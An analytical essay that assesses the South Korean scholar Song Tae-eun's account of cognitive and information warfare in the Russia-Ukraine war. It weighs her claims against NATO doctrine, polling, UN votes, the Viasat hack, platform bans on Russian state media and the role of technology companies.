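# Song Tae-eun's analyses of information and cognitive warfare in the Russia-Ukraine war

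## Song Tae-eun's writings on the war and what she means by cognitive warfare

Song Tae-eun is a South Korean scholar of international relations who studies how states fight over what soldiers, leaders and ordinary people believe. She is an assistant professor at the Korea National Diplomatic Academy, the foreign ministry's training and research body. According to *Tae-Eun Song*, her profile at the Brussels research centre CSDS, she took her doctorate at Seoul National University, sits on the advisory committee of South Korea's Cyber Operations Command and holds army commendations. Much of her work concerns the Russia-Ukraine war, which began when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and became a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Her book for general readers, *Cognitive Warfare: Psychological Tactics of Brain-Hacking*, came out in June 2025.

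### From psychological to cognitive warfare

Song's vocabulary changed as the war went on. In 2021 she published an article on the aims and tactics of "cyber psychological warfare", which she treated as one instrument of hybrid threats, or pressure that mixes military and non-military means. Her main study of the war appeared in 2022 in volume 62 of the Korean Journal of International Relations (pages 213 to 255). The National Assembly Library's record gives its English title as "Information and psychological warfare of 2022 Russia-Ukraine War", with a subtitle that refers to a competition of narratives, digital platforms and "convening power", the gathering of states, companies and publics on one's own side. None of the article's 76 references has the word "cognitive" in its title.

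She then wrote two studies for the academy's research institute, the Institute of Foreign Affairs and National Security (IFANS). The 2023 study covers online influence operations and national security. The 2024 study covers the Israel-Hamas war and has "cyber cognitive warfare" in its title. In September 2024 she gave an overview of the subject in Song (2024), *현대 전쟁의 사이버 인지전과 뇌과학의 무기화* ("Cyber cognitive warfare in modern war and the weaponisation of brain science"), an essay for the Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi) in South Korea. Another IFANS report, on cyber threats and South Korea's cyber diplomacy in the Indo-Pacific, appears in Korea University's *기타자료* ("other materials") for February 2025. On 10 April 2025 she lectured to students at Chung-Ang University in Seoul.

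The 2024 essay is the best source for what Song means by cognitive warfare, because she defines her terms there in her own words. Her lecture is reported in a summary by one of its hosts, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (*Cyber and Cognitive Warfare in the Digital Age*, 2025), which is weaker evidence. According to the summary, she described cognitive warfare as the manipulation of perception through disinformation campaigns, social division and psychological pressure. That is narrower than the account in the essay, where perception matters because decisions depend on it.

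### What she means by the term

In the essay, Song defines cognitive warfare as a form of war that attacks the enemy's process of cognition. The attacker works on how the enemy's leaders, commanders and public perceive and think, so that they decide and act to the attacker's advantage. She describes three effects:

- **Division:** the attacker sets the enemy against its allies and friends, or gets them to pursue different interests.
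- **Diversion:** a threat or issue, real or invented, draws the enemy's attention away from its objective.
- **Overload:** the attacker sends out so much information that the enemy can no longer pick out what matters.

Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's concept of cognitive warfare, and Peter Clarke, an author of NATO communications doctrine, describe a case from outside the war that shows how overload works in Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026). After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, Russia put out dozens of explanations, including that the British had staged it, that the nerve agent came from a British laboratory, and that the Skripals had poisoned themselves. The explanations could work without anyone believing them, as long as people concluded that the truth was unknowable. The tactic failed in this case because Britain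 published its intelligence and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers.

Song adds that the ultimate aim is to disrupt and destroy the enemy's decision-making. This doesn't fit perfectly with the first half of her definition, because steering an enemy towards a choice that suits the attacker is different from destroying its ability to choose. A commander who cannot tell which reports matter may freeze, or may do something rash that helps nobody. Division, diversion and overload mostly damage the enemy's ability to choose. Steering requires the attacker to know a good deal about how the enemy thinks, which may be part of why Song calls information operations the most important element of cognitive warfare.

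Song uses "information operations" to mean collecting information about the enemy and seeking an information advantage on the battlefield. Today that requires access to the networks that carry information, which makes those networks targets. Her example is Russia's malware attack on the satellite company Viasat an hour before the invasion. Russia attacked Viasat because Ukraine's army used its service for command and control. Song defines psychological operations as wartime messages meant to break the enemy's morale and will to resist, and to strengthen the resolve of one's own side and its allies.

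NATO divides psychological and information operations differently from Song. Krewson and Clarke imagine a campaign that combines heavy bombardment with leaflets telling enemy soldiers that their commanders have abandoned them. Psychological operations staff write and deliver the leaflets. Information operations staff decide that the effect is worth pursuing and coordinate everything that supports it, including the bombardment. Song uses "information operations" for something closer to intelligence work plus control of the networks.

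A few more of her terms recur. She calls cognitive warfare in peacetime a cyber influence operation, which is organised online activity meant to sway another country's public opinion. Disinformation is false or manipulated information spread on purpose, whereas misinformation is false information, whatever the intent. A narrative is a story about who is to blame, what is at stake and what should be done. Strategic communication is the coordinated use of messages and actions by all parts of a government to achieve a policy aim.

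### A new kind of war, or more of the old one?

Song concedes that psychological warfare and cognitive warfare are "in effect almost the same concept", which many writers on the subject avoid admitting. She then asks why people now prefer the newer term.

Song's explanation is partly that the internet and social media carry messages across borders instantly, to far larger audiences than before. When two states are in dispute, each can more easily win over world opinion, or sway the public in the other country until its government changes course. Influence operations are now possible at any time. She also points to automation, since AI algorithms let an attacker easily produce messages and narratives and spread them quickly to a mass audience.

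On their face, these reasons do not describe a new kind of warfare. Changes in speed, reach and cost are differences of degree. Radio already crossed borders instantly in the Cold War, and the propaganda contest of those years, which Song names as a forerunner, also included continuous peacetime influence.

People inside NATO disagree about how much of cognitive warfare is new. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the head of NATO's transformation command, calls it a "paradigm shift" and far more than an evolution in information operations in a foreword for a NATO magazine, Vandier (2025), *Cognitive Warfare*. In the same issue, Krewson (2025), *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, agrees with sceptics that cognitive warfare is not new, but argues that the pace of change, the reach of technology and the growing knowledge of behaviour and the brain are. NATO's Chief Scientist takes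 much the same view in NATO's 2025 report *Cognitive Warfare*.

That report also describes cognitive warfare as broader than psychological operations, because it can use any means, need not aim at a specific audience, isn't solely a military matter, and often seeks chaos without the attacker knowing what behaviour will follow. These differences are real, but the report is using NATO doctrine's definition of psychological operations, which covers planned activities directed at approved audiences. Song is comparing cognitive warfare with psychological warfare in the wide sense, including Cold War propaganda. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from these different comparisons, and her claim that the two are "almost the same" still holds.

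Krewson and Clarke have a better argument for a difference in kind. On their view, an act counts as cognitive warfare because of its purpose, and messages are only one means among several. Suppose a commander destroys a bridge to cut a supply route, and local people conclude that their government can't protect them. The effect on their minds is a by-product. If the commander picks the same bridge because of what its loss will mean to them, the strike is part of cognitive warfare. The distinction is useful, though air forces were bombing cities to break civilian morale long before anyone spoke of cognitive warfare.

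Attacks on the AI systems that advise commanders, or decide for them, are the most plausible candidate for something new, though they fall outside Song's two reasons. She expects them to become part of cognitive warfare, and Krewson also counts machine cognition as a target. They would be a different activity from dropping leaflets, which can demoralise people but not programs. In the 2024 essay, though, such attacks are a forecast, and what Song documents from the wars themselves is familiar activity on a larger scale and at a faster pace.

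Large influence campaigns also do not guarantee results. Russia has tried intensively and widely to influence Ukrainian soldiers and civilians, but Chatham House finds little evidence of substantial strategic impact inside Ukraine since February 2022. Krewson and Clarke, who want NATO to do more in this field, admit that the empirical record for influence operations of every type is thin.

### Crimea and the NATO concept

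Song starts her history of cognitive warfare in 2014, when, she writes, Russia easily invaded Ukraine through psychological warfare and annexed Crimea. She says that NATO took the threat more seriously than anyone else, and that NATO research in 2016 and 2017 led to the view that the human mind would become a sixth space of operations, after land, sea, air, cyberspace and outer space.

Deception surely helped Russia take Crimea, but it is unclear from this case what it would have achieved without troops. Russian soldiers without insignia occupied the peninsula's parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases, and Russia already had a naval base at Sevastopol. The Crimean operation may even have weakened later efforts. Chatham House attributes Russia's poor results inside Ukraine since 2022 partly to the length of the conflict, which had long since accustomed Ukrainians to the methods.

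NATO's own chronology differs from Song's in places. The Chief Scientist's report begins its account in 2020, when an innovation hub under Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops NATO's future ways of fighting, began to explore cognitive warfare and suggested a sixth domain, the "Human Domain". France hosted the first scientific meeting in June 2021. By April 2025 NATO's science organisation had set up 20 research activities on the subject, with 26 allied and partner nations taking part. The same report states that NATO does not recognise cognition as a separate domain.

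Song also writes that NATO's Allied Command Transformation developed the cognitive warfare concept into the Warfighting Capstone Concept, the alliance's long-range guide to how it should fight. But the cognitive warfare concept seems to have developed from the capstone concept, which dates from 2021. The command describes the cognitive warfare concept as one item in the agenda for carrying out the capstone concept.

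Song wrote in September 2024 that NATO's Military Committee was due to give the cognitive warfare concept final approval that year. This was a fair reading of the official timetable, since NATO Allied Command Transformation had promised in *Happening in 2024* (2024) to release the concept within the year. On 3 July 2024, however, the command was still developing the text with more than 20 member nations, according to its announcement *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024). Krewson and Clarke, writing in September 2026, call the concept "recently approved" and cite it as a document of 2025, but give neither the day nor the approving body. The approval therefore almost certainly came later than Song expected.

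By 2026 the NATO Defense College was presenting cognitive warfare to military educators as a shared framework, but agreement on terminology has been slower. Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) noted in January that the US Congress had given the Pentagon until 31 March to define the term. In a June newsletter from NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), Krewson still called for a formal taxonomy, because allied discussions confuse the warfare itself with the tactics and tools used in it.

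Song defines cognitive warfare as an attack by one side on the other's thinking. NATO settled on a different definition, "the fight for cognitive superiority", and Krewson and Clarke insist that cognitive warfare is a contest, like land or naval warfare, and never something that one state does to another. Song's definition is easier to test, because one can ask whose decision an operation was meant to change and whether it changed. To test NATO's, one would first have to define "cognitive superiority".

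### Kim Eun-young's criticism

Song's reliance on NATO is open to an objection that Kim Eun-young, who teaches police administration at Catholic Kwandong University in South Korea, raises in *해외 인지전 사례 분석연구* ("An analysis of cognitive warfare cases abroad"). Kim argues that Koreans learned of cognitive warfare through the 2022 war but adopted the American and NATO account of that war. Russia has its own long tradition, which treats cyber and psychological operations as parts of a single information war. Korean scholars have studied that tradition far less, and Kim therefore reads the present war as a continuation of Russian operations from before the annexation of Crimea.

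Kim criticizes the Korean debate in general, but the description fits Song fairly well. Her 2024 history of the concept is about NATO's work on it. Her 2022 article cites American military manuals on information and psychological operations. Its Russian sources include an essay by Vladimir Putin and several pieces from the state broadcaster Russia Today, but no work of Russian military theory.

One reply is that her definition specifies a target, the enemy's decisions, but not whose doctrine the attacker follows. She applies it to Hamas and Israel as readily as to Russia and Ukraine. *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare*, from the Institute for the Study of War, describes Russia's approach with a very similar definition, centred on influencing an opponent's reasoning, decisions and finally actions. Russian theorists also have a close counterpart in "reflexive control", which means feeding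 opponents information so that they choose, apparently freely, what you want them to.

This answers the charge that the concept cannot fit Russia, but it does less to fill the gap in explanation that Kim points to. A definition broad enough to cover every belligerent doesn't explain why Russia pairs network attacks with propaganda, or what Russian planners count as success. Answering those questions requires reading Russian sources. Song's 2022 term, "information and psychological warfare", was a better guide to them, since it is almost word for word the name that Kim gives to the Russian practice.

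## How narratives win support in the war

Song's 2022 article describes the information war between Russia and Ukraine as a competition in narratives, digital platforms and "convening power". Each side needs a story, channels to carry it and supporters who will act on it. "Convening power" is a slightly misleading translation of Song's Korean phrase, *se moeugi*, which is closer to gathering strength by rallying supporters. In English, the term usually means the ability to bring people together for a meeting.

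The frame is useful because it distinguishes a story's popularity from the help it brings, since people can admire a country without sending it anything. For a story to bring help, a side has to make a claim, evidence has to make the claim credible, an audience has to accept it, and governments or citizens have to act on it. A campaign can fail at any of these steps, and Song's references include press coverage of several episodes that show where failures occur.

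### From a claim to support

Vladimir Putin said in December 2021 that events in the Donbas looked like genocide. Russian-backed separatists had been fighting Ukraine in this eastern region since 2014. When he announced the invasion on 24 February 2022, he gave protecting the region's people as a reason. The claim needed evidence of mass killing, but the available evidence contradicted it. UN monitors counted 25 civilian deaths from the conflict in 2021, on both sides of the front line, compared with more than 2,000 in 2014. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its military operations, and noted that it had no evidence of the alleged genocide. So the claim failed at the second step with most foreign governments. It could still persuade Russians, who heard it from state television with little to contradict it.

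Denials can succeed more easily, since they only need to create doubt. On 9 March 2022 a Russian air strike hit a maternity hospital in Mariupol. Over the next two days Russian officials said that Ukrainian fighters had taken over the building and driven out the patients, and also that Ukraine had staged the attack. These claims aren't very consistent, since the first explains why Russia might have bombed the hospital and the second implies that it didn't. But like the many explanations for the Skripal poisoning, they didn't have to be consistent to cause confusion. They failed with Western audiences largely because Associated Press journalists were in the city and photographed rescuers carrying out a wounded pregnant woman, who later died along with her baby.

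Bucha, a town near Kyiv, is the clearest case of the whole sequence. Russian troops left at the end of March 2022, and pictures of dead civilians in the streets appeared within days. Russia said that Ukraine had staged them. Satellite photographs from the American company Maxar then showed bodies in one of the same streets in mid-March, when Russian troops still held the town. Support for Ukraine followed quickly. On 7 April the UN General Assembly voted 93 to 24 to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council, and the next day the European Union adopted a ban on Russian coal.

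But 58 countries abstained in that vote, among them Brazil, India and South Africa. India had condemned the killings two days earlier and called for an independent investigation, without naming a culprit. It evidently believed that the killings had happened, but this belief did not lead it to act against Russia.

Volodymyr Zelensky's street videos worked differently, because they showed evidence for what he was saying. On the evening of 25 February 2022, amid rumours that he had fled, the Ukrainian president filmed himself and his closest aides outside the presidential offices in Kyiv and told viewers that they were all still there. Anyone who recognised the building could check the claim. Standing there was dangerous, so the video was also good evidence of his resolve. He used the same method in late October 2022, when he gave his evening address from a dark street after Russian strikes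 had left millions of households without electricity.

ICDS's *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a commentary from an Estonian defence research centre, describes that address. It argues that Ukraine's messages resonate partly because of Zelensky's skill, but also because they express values the audience already holds, such as justice, sovereignty and the rule of law. This is plausible for Europe, but values can't fully explain support for Ukraine. Many governments outside the West value sovereignty at least as highly and voted to condemn the invasion, but would not impose sanctions.

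The story of the "Ghost of Kyiv" spread without evidence. In the first days of the war, Ukrainians shared claims that a fighter pilot had shot down six Russian aircraft in a day, and official Ukrainian accounts helped to spread them. One popular clip came from a video game. At the end of April 2022, Ukraine's air force said that the pilot was a legend Ukrainians had made up. The admission seems to have done Ukraine very little harm, perhaps because no foreign government had based a decision on the story. A false claim about Bucha would have been far more damaging. The legend mostly helped morale at home, where people had their own reasons to want it to be true.

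Domestic support is also part of convening power. Asmolov (2022), in *The transformation of participatory warfare*, used a dataset of digital platforms to study how people came to volunteer through them during the war. He links the forms of volunteering to narratives about statehood, meaning what people believed their state was and what they owed it. This link suggests that narratives can help shape what people do for a cause, as well as how they feel about it, but it doesn't prove that the narratives caused the volunteering. People who already felt loyal to the state may have been more willing both to accept the narratives and to help.

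### Publishing secrets early

In her 2024 essay, Song argues that Western governments strengthened Ukraine by pre-emptively supplying sensitive intelligence on the war and on Russia's forces. She says this made Ukraine's information and narratives more persuasive and helped give it an information advantage on the battlefield.

Publishing intelligence influences audiences, so Song's claim about persuasion depends on what governments published. Passing intelligence to Ukraine's army helps on the battlefield, and usually works best in secret. In May 2022 President Joe Biden told officials that media reports about American intelligence sharing with Ukraine were counterproductive.

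The American and British governments published a good deal of intelligence before the invasion. Paxton (2022), a NATO public affairs chief, gives two examples in *Operationalizing Intelligence*. On 25 January 2022 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told Parliament of intelligence that Russia intended to install a puppet regime in Ukraine. On 15 February Biden contradicted Russia's claim that it had withdrawn forces. Earlier that month, American officials had said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war.

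Disclosing intelligence early was meant to reach audiences before Russia's narrative did. An audience that has already been warned that Russia will invent an excuse will see the excuse as confirming the warning. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* calls this approach unprecedented and says it can be used to deter Russia, counter its narrative and put diplomatic pressure on it. The disclosures failed to deter Russia, which invaded anyway. The case for the diplomatic benefit is stronger. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, credits selected disclosures with helping to keep NATO together on Ukraine. Takagi, in *How the US Conquered Information Warfare in Ukraine with Open-Source Intelligence*, goes further and argues, much as Song does, that disclosure gave the United States an advantage in the information war.

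Before 24 February the disclosures contradicted Ukraine's message, which is the difficulty for Song's version. In late January Zelensky complained to foreign journalists that talk of an imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. Biden later said that Zelensky "didn't want to hear" the American warnings. Some allies were also doubtful, partly because they remembered the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

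The disclosures gained most of their credibility when Russia did what Washington and London had said it would do. Western governments had been right about plans that Russia had denied, which probably made Russia's later denials over Mariupol and Bucha harder to believe. Song's claim is therefore sound for the period after the invasion, but Western intelligence did not lend weight to a Ukrainian story from the start.

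### Was Ukraine ahead?

Song reports the general assessment that Ukraine has the upper hand over Russia in cyber cognitive warfare, thanks to Western support. She gives no figures for this, although she counts posts and followers for the Israel-Hamas war. Others reached similar verdicts, though Tali, a former deputy head of NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, was a little more careful. He wrote in *Russian General Staff has already lost the information war* that Ukraine had not yet won, but that Russia's generals had already lost. His evidence was that Russian disinformation had not succeeded in the Western media, but most of the world's population lives outside the West.

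*Putin's New Propaganda Battle* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2022) points out that success in information warfare is much harder to measure than in conventional war, where conquered territory shows who is winning. Polls and votes are the best substitutes, and their results vary by audience.

**Western publics** strongly supported Ukraine in 2022. A Pew Research Center poll that March found that 72% of Americans had confidence in Zelensky to do the right thing in world affairs. By spring 2024, that had fallen to 48%. The share who thought the United States was giving Ukraine too much support rose from 7% in March 2022 to 30% in February 2025. Opinion in the European Union moved less. About two thirds of EU citizens backed paying for military equipment for Ukraine in 2022, and just under 60% still did in spring 2025.

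*Strategic Communications During the War* (2025), which draws on a diplomat's speech in the Ukrainian city of Chernivtsi that April, describes a shift in some countries from unconditional support to "fatigue" with a long confrontation. This shift doesn't mean that people had come to believe Russia, since they can tire of a war without changing their minds about who started it. An automated analysis of 93,217 Facebook and Instagram posts by major news outlets and political actors in seven countries found Russian narratives in Germany, Hungary and Italy, but hardly any in France, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden. Right-wing populists accounted for most of the German and Italian messages with these narratives, while in Hungary the media repeated them too. These figures can't show how many readers were convinced.

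Ukraine and the West have had the least success with **Russians at home**. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 81% of respondents supported the actions of the armed forces in March 2022 and 78% in August 2025. But Russia had closed independent media, restricted Facebook and Twitter, and made "fake news" about the army punishable by up to 15 years in prison, so people had good reason to hide their views from an interviewer.

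In spring 2022, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub used a list experiment to measure support for the war without requiring Russians to state their views openly. They showed one group a list of harmless items and another group the same list with the war added, then asked how many items each person supported, but not which ones. The difference between the groups' averages put support for the war at an estimated 53%, compared with 68% when people were asked directly. Fear seems to inflate the polls considerably, but even the lower figure is about half the population. By August 2025 Levada also found 66% in favour of peace talks, so support for the army was not the same as a wish to keep fighting.

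The claim that Ukraine leads the information war is weakest for **audiences in Africa, Asia and Latin America**. Social Europe's *Russia is winning the information war* (2023) argued that Europeans see Ukraine's struggle as a defence of universal norms, while much of the world does not. In 2022, Roberto Foa and colleagues at Cambridge combined 30 survey projects covering 137 countries. In liberal democracies 87% of people had a negative view of Russia, but in the rest of the world 66% had a positive one. The 66% figure is heavily influenced by China and India, some of the data predate the invasion, and a positive view of Russia doesn't necessarily mean approval of the war. A poll for the European Council on Foreign Relations around the start of 2023 asked about the war itself. In India 54% wanted it to stop as soon as possible even if Ukraine had to give up territory, compared with 30% across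 nine EU countries.

Votes in the UN General Assembly record what governments were willing to do, at least on paper.

| Date | Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Demands that Russia withdraw | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| 7 April 2022 | Suspends Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93 | 24 | 58 |
| 23 February 2023 | Calls for a just peace and Russian withdrawal | 141 | 7 | 32 |
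| 24 February 2025 | Ukrainian-backed text on a just peace | 93 | 18 | 65 |

The resolutions contained different demands, so their vote counts aren't strictly comparable, but the 2023 and 2025 texts are similar enough for the loss of 48 votes to be meaningful. The United States joined Russia in voting against the 2025 text. Even in March 2022, only 28 of Africa's 54 states voted for the resolution.

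Ukraine also wanted more from these countries than Russia did. It wanted them to join sanctions or send aid, whereas Russia needed them only to keep trading and stay out of the war. By that standard Russia's narrative did well, even though few foreign governments openly endorsed it. Chatham House judges that Russia's campaigns failed strategically inside Ukraine but succeeded against Western countries and elsewhere in the world. Song's 2024 verdict is right about Western opinion in the first two years of the war, but it was too broad as a claim about the whole world. By 2025 Ukraine's lead had shrunk in the United States as well.

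### The message or the invasion?

Most of the early support for Ukraine was probably a response to the invasion itself. Ukraine had been publicizing Russian aggression since 2014 with modest results. In January 2022 Germany offered Ukraine 5,000 helmets. On 26 February, two days into the full-scale war, Germany promised 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 anti-aircraft missiles, a change too large to be explained by a month's improvement in Ukrainian communication.

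Finland is an even clearer case, because Ukraine was not campaigning for Finns to join NATO. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found 19% in favour of joining in 2017. Support was 53% in a poll it commissioned for 23 to 25 February 2022, and 76% by May. Finns, who share a long border with Russia, had seen it attack another neighbour.

The regional pattern also fits this explanation. Zelensky's videos were available almost everywhere, but support for Ukraine was strongest among countries that felt threatened by Russia or were allied with those that did. The comparison isn't perfect, since Europeans also had much less access to Russian state media than Africans or Latin Americans did.

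The effect of messaging on support for Ukraine is hard to isolate. *Seizing the narrative in a global information war* (2026) is a case study of how Zelensky used the mainstream media to reach the world in the first 100 days. The invasion was also most shocking then, so the study can describe his strategy but can't easily show how much of the response was due to it. Messaging most likely made a small difference, by keeping attention on Ukraine and making it embarrassing for friendly governments to delay. Zelensky's decision to stay in Kyiv surely mattered more than the videos, though without them fewer people would have known about it so soon.

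The American reversal in 2025 is also hard to explain by messaging, since Ukraine's story had barely changed. The United States had a new president, Donald Trump, who said in February that Ukraine "should have never started it". In March his government stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. Song attributes Ukraine's lead to Western support, but that support depended on who held office in Washington.

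## Platforms, technology companies and AI in the information war

Companies provided much of the Western help behind Ukraine's early lead. Song treats networks as military targets, but she also thinks that controlling them helps a side spread its story. In her 2024 essay, she argues that Russia was at a technical disadvantage because Western companies have a near-monopoly on the internet and social media platforms.

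### The attack on Viasat

Viasat sold broadband in Europe through a satellite called KA-SAT. Russian hackers broke into the system that managed the network, not the satellite itself, and sent commands that wiped the memory of customers' modems, which then could not restart. A US National Security Agency official said the modems "had to go back to the factory", according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service, and Viasat sent out 30,000 new modems, according to Just Security's *AcidRain Malware and Viasat Network Downtime in Ukraine*. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reports that the attack also affected 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

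Song's explanation for Russia's choice of target is fairly well supported. Reuters reviewed government contracts showing that KA-SAT connected Ukrainian military and police units to the internet. Song's statement that Ukraine was commanding its army through Viasat suggests heavy reliance, but the contracts don't show how much those units relied on it.

She also calls the attack the largest cyberattack ever carried out in wartime. That depends on what counts as large and as wartime. In June 2017, while Ukraine was fighting in the Donbas, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data at Ukrainian organisations and then at companies around the world. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, so NotPetya was surely larger, at least by cost.

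The Viasat hack's military effect is its most disputed aspect. In March 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of a huge loss in communications at the very start of the war. That September, he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the hack had not had a huge impact on military communications (*Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, Zero Day). EuRepoC (2023), a European research group that tracks cyber incidents, also judged that the hack had a limited impact on the army and police.

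Zhora's second statement doesn't quite settle what effect the Viasat hack had. Bateman (2022), in *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, points out that Kyiv had reasons to sound upbeat and Viasat to avoid embarrassment. He quotes one expert who called the hack perhaps the most strategically important wartime cyber operation in history, and another who said it gave Russia no military advantage. Bateman thinks ordinary radio jamming helped Russian troops near Kyiv. He thinks the hack may have made Ukrainian communications worse, but nobody has confirmed this. Song gives the attack's size and purpose but not its result, so readers could easily assume it worked.

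Some writers put more weight on the attack. An article in War on the Rocks dates the start of the war to the Viasat intrusion and treats it as the first case of a lasting pattern in which hacking precedes missile strikes. Ukrainian authorities built a system that uses cyber incidents to predict the time and place of strikes, with a reported accuracy of 60 to 65%. This is some evidence that the hacking and the strikes are coordinated, but it is hard to judge how strong without the number of false alarms.

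Bateman's wider findings fit less well with Song's account of cognitive warfare, which joins attacks on networks to attacks on morale. Physical weapons seem to have done far more damage than hacking to almost every type of target that Russia attacked both ways, including communications. Bateman also found that Russian hackers had given influence operations only minimal known support, so Russia apparently did little to combine attacks on networks with attacks on morale in the first ten months of the war.

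### Blocking Russian state media

Song writes that Meta and Google closed the pages of the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik and TASS and blocked updates to their apps. In her view, this effectively stopped Russia's narrative from spreading online to Ukrainians and the rest of the world.

The companies acted partly because the law required it. The European Union banned RT and Sputnik on 2 March 2022, and the companies had to comply within the EU. Elsewhere they moved at different speeds. YouTube, which Google owns, blocked Russian state-funded channels worldwide that same month. Meta banned RT worldwide only in September 2024, the month Song's essay came out, and until then RT's Spanish-language Facebook page had kept millions of followers. This is consistent with Russian messaging doing better in Latin America than in Europe, though history and interests also explain much of that difference.

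Inside Ukraine there was less left to block, because Kyiv had taken Russian television channels off the air from 2014 and banned the Russian social network VKontakte in 2017. Chatham House argues that Ukrainians were also long used to Russian methods. Telegram, the most important wartime platform, was not Western in Song's sense. It belongs to the Russian-born Pavel Durov and operates from Dubai. In a 2023 survey by USAID and Internews, 72% of Ukrainians said they got news from it. Both sides' armies and propagandists relied on it. Ukraine banned it from official devices in September 2024, fearing that Russia could access the data.

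So the blocking probably mattered most in the EU. Song's "effectively" is too strong for the rest of the world, and in Ukraine's case Song credits the companies with something the state had mostly done already.

### Starlink, Microsoft and Clearview AI

Song's 2024 essay doesn't mention Starlink, Microsoft or Clearview AI, although all three support her point about access to networks and data.

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, reached Ukraine within days of the invasion and became the army's main communications link at the front. Microsoft and Amazon helped the government move its data to servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. The Korea Times (2026) notes that Estonia had set up a "data embassy" in Luxembourg in 2017, with the same diplomatic protection as a physical embassy, but that Ukraine was the first country to move data on such a scale during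 a war.

Clearview AI's support for Ukraine was closer to psychological operations. The American facial recognition company gave Ukraine free access to software that matches faces against billions of photographs from the internet, many of them from VKontakte. The Washington Post reported in April 2022 that Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers. Volunteer hackers said they had used the results to tell 582 Russian families that a relative had died, sometimes by sending photographs of the body. The aim was to get past Russian censorship and turn families against the war. Evidence that this worked is hard to find, and it could just as easily have made grieving families hate Ukraine.

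According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, Song's 2025 lecture cited Tom Burt, a Microsoft executive, for the view that the invasion really began on 23 February 2022, with a cyberattack on more than 300 Ukrainian systems. Tobias Liebetrau and Jeppe T. Jacobsen examine this kind of reliance on Microsoft in a 2025 article in the European Journal of International Relations. In the University of Copenhagen's *Digital infrastructure reshapes the logic of war*, Liebetrau says that Microsoft helps define the threat because intelligence services and EU institutions cite its reports. Bateman adds that critics have accused the company of overstating some Russian operations, and that Western technology firms have a market incentive to present their help as essential.

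### What private help costs

Liebetrau's best-known example of a company making military policy needs a correction. According to the university's summary, Musk switched off Starlink over Crimea. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, first gave the same account but later corrected it. Coverage there was already off, and Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on for an attack on the Russian fleet. The example still supports Liebetrau's point, because a private citizen decided whether an attack could go ahead. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered coverage cut during Ukraine's counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

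SpaceX later used the same power against Russia. On 4 February 2026 it disconnected hundreds of Starlink terminals that Russian troops were using in occupied Ukraine, according to The Spectator Australia's *How Silicon Valley is calling the shots on the battlefields of Ukraine* (2026). Ukrainian military intelligence had reported Russian use of Starlink two years earlier.

Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, go further than Liebetrau, arguing that companies now shape what an army thinks it needs as well as supplying it. Their main example is Palantir, an American data analysis company that claims its software drives most targeting in Ukraine, though there is little independent verification of this. A firm whose share price depends on looking successful in war has reasons to exaggerate, and may change its loyalties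 if it can earn more elsewhere. In response, Ukraine developed Delta, its own digital map and battle management system, which most of its military now uses.

Ukraine had little choice but to accept technology companies' help in 2022. *Big Tech's Role in the Ukraine War* (2025), a Center for Military Studies notice about Liebetrau's article, suggests that Ukraine might have lost the war without it. Nobody can test that, but accepting the help was clearly right. Deciding what to do once an army depends on that help is harder, and building a system like Delta takes years.

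Governments still have control over the companies. In March 2025, when Washington paused intelligence sharing, Maxar suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images that it supplied through an American government programme. Three years earlier, Maxar's images had refuted Russia's story about Bucha. Song is right to treat companies as part of Western support in 2022, but the companies that own information channels have their own aims, and so do the governments they answer to.

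### Israel and Hamas as a test

Song discusses the war between Israel and Hamas at greater length than Ukraine and reaches the opposite result, which makes it a useful check on the argument about channels. Israel had an organised system of state messaging and paid platforms to carry advertisements, many aimed at Europeans, about the victims of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. But Song judges that supporters of Hamas overwhelmed Israel online within weeks.

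Song's figures come from The Economist, which used AI to classify posts, and from Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts.

| Figure in Song's essay | Period in 2023 | Source she names |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as many pro-Palestinian as pro-Israeli posts on Instagram, X and YouTube | 7 to 23 October | The Economist |
| 312,000 pro-Hamas posts | First two days | Cyabra |
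| 616 posts by one account | First two days | Cyabra |
| 530 million viewers for fake accounts | First two days | Apparently Cyabra |
| About 40,000 fake accounts, with one in four pro-Hamas accounts a bot | By October | Apparently Cyabra |
| 210,000 posts from pro-Palestinian accounts, 17,000 from pro-Israeli ones | 23 to 30 October | None |

The 312,000 posts in two days work out to about 108 a minute, not one every few minutes as Song writes. Her description fits the single account, which posted about once every five minutes.

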